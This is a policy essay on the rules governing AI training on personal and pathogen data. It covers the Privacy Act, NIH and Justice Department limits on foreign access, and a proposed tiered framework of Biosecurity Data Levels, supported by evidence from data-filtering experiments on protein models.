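The Privacy Act of 1974 covers records about citizens and permanent residents that an agency looks up by name or another personal identifier. An agency needs a person's written consent to disclose such a record unless an exception applies. The "routine use" exception allows disclosures compatible with the purpose for which the agency collected the record, after the agency gives public notice and allows 30 days for comment. Another exception allows transfers for statistical research if the records no longer identify anyone.

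The Act has no specific rule on training AI. An agency that wanted to give disability claims to an AI company would have to argue that training is compatible with paying benefits. That argument might work for a model that detects fraudulent claims, but it would be hard to make for a general chatbot. The Act also generally doesn't cover data that universities hold under grants, including much health research data. Protection for those data depends on consent forms, grant terms and certificates that forbid researchers to disclose identifiable information except in specific situations.

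Civil liberties groups have focused on administrative records. In February 2025, the Electronic Frontier Foundation sued the federal personnel office for giving DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting team, access to government workers' files. The Electronic Privacy Information Center filed a similar suit, and in September it joined a class action against the pooling of Social Security, immigration and other records. The American Civil Liberties Union sued for documents about DOGE's access to Social Security and veterans' data. In March 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to remove barriers to sharing unclassified records with one another.

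The groups argue that people gave the government this information to get a job or a benefit, usually without a real choice, and that the Privacy Act exists to stop agencies from using it for something else. Early rulings were mixed. In June 2025, a federal judge in New York ordered limits on DOGE's access to the personnel files. That same month, the Supreme Court let DOGE see Social Security records while a separate case continued.

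These cases don't concern scientific datasets, and the groups could win all of them without affecting any climate model. But linked records make re-identification easier. Someone who has a file with names, birth years, counties and treatment dates can much more easily identify people in a health file that gives the same details without names. The objection about consent also applies more strongly to training than to ordinary sharing, because a person who withdraws from a study can't easily have their data removed from a trained model.

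### Training inside a secure environment

The AI Action Plan calls for scientific datasets that respect individual rights and protect civil liberties, privacy and confidentiality, but it doesn't explain how agencies should weigh these protections against access. Its proposal for secure research environments is more useful, because developers would have no copy of the data to lose, sell or match against other files.

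The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA, 2026) has urged NIH to support reproducible AI development within controlled-access environments. For linked datasets, it also recommends federated analysis, in which a model trains at each institution, in turn or in parallel, and only the model's updates leave the site.

None of this stops a model from memorising records. One solution is to keep the model inside the secure environment and let outsiders send it questions. NIH already allows something similar for imputation, which uses statistics to fill gaps in a genome. Researchers upload partial genomes to a secure server, which fills the gaps using controlled-access data, returns encrypted results and deletes the data after seven days. Outsiders could still extract some information by asking repeated questions, so the operator would need to limit and monitor queries.

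The alternative is to test a model before releasing it. The random-label test gives reviewers a clear measure, but developers have to train a second model with the labels added, which could double the cost of a large project. A good score shows only that the tested attacks failed. Testing and some added noise might make release reasonable for a large dataset such as All of Us, but keeping the model inside the system where it was trained is safer when the data cover only a few hundred patients.

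### Rules on foreign access

Two sets of rules limit foreign access to personal data. Since 4 April 2025, NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) has barred institutions in China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela from its controlled-access repositories. The ban depends on the institution's location, not the researcher's citizenship, so a Chinese citizen at a university in Ohio can still apply. NIH (2025) later set common security and access standards for these repositories, with the last requirements taking effect in February 2026.

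The Justice Department's rule, *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025), extends beyond NIH to companies and private researchers. It took effect on 8 April 2025 and covers the same six countries, according to CU Anschutz's *Bulk Sensitive Data Access Rule*. It limits access by "covered persons", who include residents of those countries and anyone the department designates. The limits apply to bulk data, even with names removed, and Stanford's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* lists the thresholds.

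| Kind of data | Bulk threshold |
|---|---|
| Human genomes | 100 US persons |
| Other human 'omic data, such as protein measurements | 1,000 US persons |
| Biometric identifiers | 1,000 US persons |
| Precise location | 1,000 US devices |
| Personal health data | 10,000 US persons |
| Personal financial data | 10,000 US persons |
| Personal identifiers, such as linked names and Social Security numbers | 100,000 US persons |

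In CustomsMobile's copy of the regulation, the bulk threshold for genomes is "more than 100". A dataset with several kinds of data is subject to the lowest threshold that applies, so 150 genomes with attached health records count as bulk. Splitting a transfer into batches doesn't avoid the threshold, because it applies to the total transferred between the same two parties over 12 months.

The regulation has an exemption for federally funded research. In one of its examples, reproduced by CustomsMobile, a US hospital with a federal grant for genomic research may send bulk genomes to a laboratory that is a covered person, if the work is part of the grant. The rule would prohibit the same contract without the grant, and a grant that pays only for equipment doesn't make the contract exempt. The funding agency can still impose its own ban, as NIH has done for its repositories.

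COGR, an association of research universities, objected in its *Response to DOJ NPRM* that the proposed rule had no exemption for non-clinical research without federal funding. It argued that such research also depends on exchanging large datasets across borders. The objection has some force, since the same experiment can be legal or illegal depending on who funds it.

### Open data and foreign rivals

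Neither set of rules works for an open download. A website can log a user's internet address, which may show a country but not the user's nationality or employer, and the user can disguise it with a cheap subscription service. Anyone who downloads the file legally can also pass it on. To enforce a limit, an agency would have to check identities, make users sign terms and act against those who break them, and the data would then no longer be open. NIH's draft policy reflects this by not counting a repository as controlled if users only have to register. The Justice Department's rule likewise excludes data already lawfully available through unrestricted, open-access repositories, according to the text on CustomsMobile.

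An agency that fears foreign use therefore has to restrict a dataset for Americans too. Supporters of openness reply that this hurts American researchers more than rivals. This argument is convincing for data that aren't personal. Rivals can keep the copies they already have, and if the Action Plan is right that adversaries have "raced ahead" in collecting data, they also need American datasets less. Every American user, however, would face forms and delays, and AMIA warns that rigid security requirements are hardest on institutions with few resources. The United States also benefits from other countries' openness. Its weather forecasts use foreign observations, and scientists around the world add structures to the Protein Data Bank.

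The reply is weaker for human genomes. American researchers already need approval to use them, for privacy reasons, so banning institutions in six countries adds little work for anyone without partners there. China restricts foreign access to its own citizens' genetic data, so there is less cooperation to lose. The ban's benefit is also modest, because it mainly stops applicants who are honest about where they are. A determined government could still steal the data or use a front company.

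### One dataset and three requests

Suppose a university uses an NIH grant to sequence the genomes of 500 Americans who have consented to general research use of their data. The university removes their names and places the data in an NIH controlled-access repository. A second US university, a US AI company and an institute in China each ask for the data to train a generative model.

| Rule | US university | US AI company | Institute in China |
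|---|---|---|---|
| NIH access rules | May use the data for an approved project | May apply for research access, or join a federally funded developer as an approved partner | Barred because of its location |
| NIH's notice on generative AI | May train with approval; may share the model only with approved collaborators; must delete it at closeout | Same terms, so it can't sell or openly release the model | Can't receive the data or the model |
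| Justice Department rule | Doesn't restrict this request, but limits passing the data to covered persons | Same; an engineer living in China could be a covered person | 500 genomes exceed the threshold; exempt only if the transfer is part of the federally funded work |

The company could get access as a partner under NIH's *Update to Standard Language for Developer Terms of Access* (2026), which covers people who build tools and infrastructure rather than do research. A partner without federal funding needs a contract with the lead developer and separate NIH approval. It may not sell the data, try to identify anyone or keep copies after the work ends. The Privacy Act would probably not affect any of the three requests, because nobody retrieves the records by name.

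The NIH and Justice Department rules overlap most for the Chinese institute. NIH would refuse it access to the repository even if the Justice Department's rule didn't block the transfer, either because the grant included a collaboration with the institute or because the dataset had only 90 genomes, too few to count as bulk data. If the participants had instead agreed to open publication and the university had posted the files online, all three could download them, train on them and keep their models.

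## Pathogen data and the case for restricting it

Privacy rules protect the people a dataset describes, so they don't prevent the misuse of data about viruses. Measurements of how a virus behaves can help a model design vaccines, but the same model might help someone make the virus more dangerous. Doni Bloomfield, a law professor at Fordham University, Jassi Pannu of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and their co-authors want governments to restrict a narrow class of these data before AI developers can obtain them. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*, makes the case for these restrictions, and *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) describes the proposed system in more detail. Dual-use data can serve both helpful and harmful purposes.

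### The argument for control at the source

The argument starts from the claim that a biological model's abilities depend closely on its training data. Computing power and coding skill are now widely available, but producing data on dangerous viruses still takes laboratories, money and expertise. The data is therefore one of the few inputs a government can still control. The government has to act early, because nobody can recall a dataset once it is on the open web.

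Other work supports the starting point. In *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), the National Academies expect biological AI tools to keep learning from large datasets. *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), a summary of one of that report's chapters, adds that well-curated datasets are scarce outside a few areas such as protein sequences and structures.

Data also matter more for these models than for chatbots. A company can train a chatbot to refuse a dangerous request, but a model that processes only DNA or protein sequences can't detect what its user intends and so can't refuse, as *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out. That review recommends leaving sensitive pathogen data out of training sets as one safeguard among several.

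Data controls have support beyond the two papers. In February 2025, some 300 people (Kong, 2025, *On Trust*) met in California for the 50th anniversary of the Asilomar conference, which had shaped the safety rules for genetic engineering. Participants drafted "entreaties", or calls for action, and 27 received the required endorsement from at least 10% of attendees, according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*. More than 100 researchers endorsed the entreaty on AI, which suggests a tiered system of "data access levels".

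These researchers endorsed the more general appeal that Bloomfield and Pannu's framework later expanded on, though Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports that they endorsed the framework itself. Four of the *Science* paper's authors, including Pannu, had also joined the appeal. The endorsement is good evidence that many specialists want some control on data, but little evidence of whether they would accept these particular levels.

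### What happened when developers left out virus data

The clearest numbers come from ESM3, a model that designs proteins. According to EvolutionaryScale's *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*, the company removed virus data from the open version's training set, along with some proteins from other organisms on a federal list of dangerous agents and toxins. The filter removed 10.6 million sequences, well under 1% of the total. EvolutionaryScale then compared the open model with one trained on unfiltered data using the same amount of computing.

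In the main test, the models predicted how mutations would affect proteins, and the company checked how well the predicted ranking matched laboratory measurements. A score of 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than chance. Another test scored predicted protein structures from 0 to 1.

| Test | Unfiltered training data | Virus data removed |
|---|---|---|
| Effects of mutations, viral proteins (28 datasets) | 0.28 | 0.17 |
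| Effects of mutations, other proteins (189 datasets) | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Structures of viral proteins | 0.60 | 0.56 |

The filtered model did about as well on viral mutations as a simple table of how often one amino acid replaces another, which contains no information about any particular virus. It lost almost nothing on other proteins. But the unfiltered model's score of 0.28 on viral mutations was already weak, and filtering barely worsened predictions of viral structures. The experiment shows that a developer can selectively weaken a model's performance on viruses, but not that the unfiltered model was dangerous.

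The developers of Evo 2, the successor to the DNA model Evo, left viruses that infect eukaryotes (the group that includes animals, plants and fungi) out of its training data. Bloomfield and colleagues report that the resulting model was poor at predicting the fitness of human viruses, or how well different variants survive and reproduce. BioNews' *Evo 2 marks first year* reports that when users prompted the model to write the genomes of such viruses, it produced only random DNA.

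Excluding viral proteins from training data has so far had a greater effect on larger models. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) studied versions of an earlier protein model, ESM-2, with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters. Removing viral proteins reduced performance on viruses more as the models grew, especially on viruses that infect humans, and largely spared performance on other proteins. The models also needed data from a particular viral family to become good at it, and did not readily transfer what they had learned from other families. This is the best evidence that a model's abilities depend on the data it was trained on. The trend could still change at larger sizes, since the biggest version of ESM3 has about 98 billion parameters and a model that large might work out the missing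 patterns from other proteins, which would make exclusion less useful.

Further training can restore some of the lost ability, so Bloomfield and Pannu want to control the data at the source instead of relying on developers to exclude it from training.

Voluntary exclusion also leaves each company to decide what is dangerous. Pannu told Axios that developers have no expert-backed guidance on which data pose a real risk, so some make their best guess and exclude viruses. Panjabi (2026) argues more generally in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* that AI biosecurity needs more than voluntary safeguards.

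In February 2026, Pannu worried about specialised biological models, not off-the-shelf chatbots. The difference between them has since narrowed. In *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale*, Tu (2026) gave AI models the start of little-studied bacterial proteins and asked them to predict the next amino acid. Anthropic's newest Claude models could do so, and Claude Fable 5.2 beat every open protein model tested. It is unclear whether Anthropic's training data included viral proteins, but developers of general-purpose models now face the same choice about what to leave out of training.

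### The five Biosecurity Data Levels

Bloomfield and Pannu's framework sorts biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, according to the dangerous abilities the data could give a model. The name resembles that of laboratory biosafety levels, but the two scales don't correspond, so an experiment in a level 3 laboratory doesn't necessarily produce level 3 data.

| Level | Data it covers | Main safeguards |
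|---|---|---|
| 0 | All biological data that the higher levels don't name | None required; monitoring is optional |
| 1 | Data that could teach a model the general make-up of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, records of use and limits on how much a user can download at once |
| 2 | Data on the traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals, such as which species they infect | Checks on users' identity, physical security keys and hidden markers that help trace leaks |
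| 3 | Data on the traits of viruses likely to infect people, such as how easily they spread | Approval of each use, and work inside a secure research environment |
| 4 | Data on changes that make potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than their natural forms | Screening of users in advance, and the strictest monitoring inside a secure environment |

Level 0 contains the vast majority of biological data, and the framework would keep all of it open. A company could still train on crop genomes, the structures of human proteins or images of cells without asking permission. The framework does not cover climate records or materials data.

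At the upper levels, Bloomfield and colleagues would not let developers take the parameters of a model trained on high-hazard data out of the secure environment. Reviewers would check other results for dangerous sequences or instructions.

This would be expensive. The secure environments cited as examples in the paper mostly handle health records, and none has been shown to support a very large training run. Some of the proposed tools are also immature. Engineers can't yet make hidden markers survive every edit to a dataset, and by the paper's own account, keeping data masked throughout an analysis "may be very difficult or impossible".

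Making the most dangerous data hard to obtain could benefit developers who publish their models, because there would be less reason to worry about releasing the parameters. Common standards for restricted data could also make those data more useful to the scientists allowed to train on them.

### Who would decide

Bloomfield and Pannu want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. Lead researchers would classify their data before collecting them, ideally with a simple tool from the board. A local or regional committee would review the classification by a fixed deadline, but the board or a group of its members would handle the most worrying kinds of experiment. Scientists could appeal to an independent body.

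Much of this design is meant to fix problems with existing oversight. The board is separate from NIH because NIH funds a large share of the research it would otherwise be judging. The deadlines and appeals are a response to NIH's controls on human genomic data, under which committees can take months to decide on a request and scientists have little chance of overturning a refusal. The rules would also cover privately funded laboratories, which several earlier biosafety policies left out.

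The hardest job would be writing definitions that different committees apply the same way. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise existing policies for asking scientists whether an experiment is "reasonably anticipated" to make a pathogen more infectious, because the phrase is too vague. Yet they use the same phrase in their own levels, which cover data "reasonably anticipated" to teach a model certain properties. They describe the levels as preliminary and leave the board to specify the virus families, types of data and quantities. Until then, two committees could easily put the same dataset on different levels.

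As drafted, levels 1 to 4 cover only viruses, so data on dangerous bacteria would fall into level 0. The focus on viruses makes sense for preventing pandemics, but EvolutionaryScale's filter also removed some proteins from listed organisms that aren't viruses.

### How much the controls would achieve

The experiments with ESM3 and Evo 2 probably overstate what the controls would do. Their developers excluded whole groups of viruses, including data that had been public for years. The proposal covers only newly created data, so existing viral sequences would remain available for training. The controls would therefore change little at first. Their value depends on whether models can learn things from new laboratory measurements that they can't learn from the public archives.

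Bloomfield and Pannu expect measurements of a virus's behaviour to matter most, because cells and organisms are so complex that it is hard to predict from genes alone how a virus will spread or cause disease. But they acknowledge that several models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone. If that approach keeps improving, the strictest safeguards will protect the less important data, and the levels will need to change. For now, some evidence supports their view. *Viral Proteins Reveal Geometry of Protein Language Models* (2026) cites tests in which models that use only sequences were less reliable on viral proteins than on standard, mostly non-viral benchmarks.

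Foreign laboratories could also publish the data that American ones had to restrict. Bloomfield and colleagues concede that the system will work in the long run only if every country with significant biological research labs adopts similar rules. One reply, from the Lawfare interview *Why Data Governance Is the Key to AI Biosecurity*, is that most of the data in the higher levels come from the United States. If so, an American rule could slow the spread of dangerous abilities even before a treaty. The rule would become less effective as foreign laboratories produced more of the same data.

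Because of these limits, the proposal is a way to gain time. That can still justify the restrictions if the restricted class of data stays small. NTI, a security nonprofit, has also proposed tiered access to biological AI tools themselves, which could help with models that already exist. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) presents that plan and the data levels as complementary.

### The COVID-19 example

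Stephen Turner, a scientist at the University of Virginia, admires the framework but asks how it would have worked in January 2020. He recounts in *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) that scientists openly shared the first genome of the new coronavirus on 10 January. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were studying the virus's structure and how it attached to human cells. Moderna and BioNTech used such data to choose their vaccine candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March.

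Turner thinks much of the early laboratory research could have fallen into level 3 or 4. The genome would have been easier to share, because the framework puts plain viral sequences in level 1. But users would still have needed managed access, whereas in 2020 anyone could download it.

The framework has an exception for this situation. In the *Science* paper, Bloomfield and colleagues recommend expert panels that could lift restrictions during an outbreak, when public health depends on current data. The companion paper applies the exception to a "significant and ongoing" outbreak. In January 2020, nobody knew how significant the outbreak would be. A panel, if one had been set up by then, would have had to decide based on a few weeks of poor information. By the time the case for an exception was obvious, vaccine developers would already have lost time.

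An automatic exception would be faster. For example, restrictions could lift as soon as health authorities confirmed that a new virus was spreading between people, unless the panel objected. But this would sometimes release dangerous data about a virus that soon died out, and the panel couldn't take the data back.

It would be safer to approve vaccine companies, public health agencies and major laboratories in advance, so they could use restricted data from the first day of an outbreak. That would have covered Moderna and BioNTech but not an unknown researcher with a useful idea, so some loss of speed seems unavoidable. Turner's example is a strong reason to settle the exception before any restrictions take effect, but a much weaker argument against controls on viruses that aren't causing an outbreak.

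### Adoption and the sequencing programme

It is unclear whether any US agency, funder or law had adopted limits of this kind by late 2026. Congress has at least discussed the wider subject, at a December 2025 House hearing where Pannu testified, *Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology*. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report on biological threats (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, August 2026), makes recommendations on governing biological data and reviews legislative proposals on biosecurity and AI.

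If Congress is slow to act, Bloomfield and colleagues want NIH to write the first version of the rules, as it did when it worked with leading geneticists on the first safety guidelines for genetic engineering. NIH could attach data controls to its grants, as it already does for human genomes. This route would be quicker, but it would not cover privately funded laboratories and would leave a major funder judging its own grantees. These are two of the problems the independent board is meant to solve.

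Restricting pathogen data would probably have little effect on the Action Plan's proposed programme to sequence organisms on federal lands. Bloomfield and Pannu don't classify the programme, but on a plain reading of their definitions, the genomes of plants, animals, fungi and bacteria belong in level 0. Samples from wild animals or soil can also contain viruses, and new sequences from viruses that infect eukaryotes would belong in level 1. The higher levels would apply only if scientists then studied what those viruses do. The agencies could therefore publish nearly all the results openly if they first screened the samples for viral sequences.
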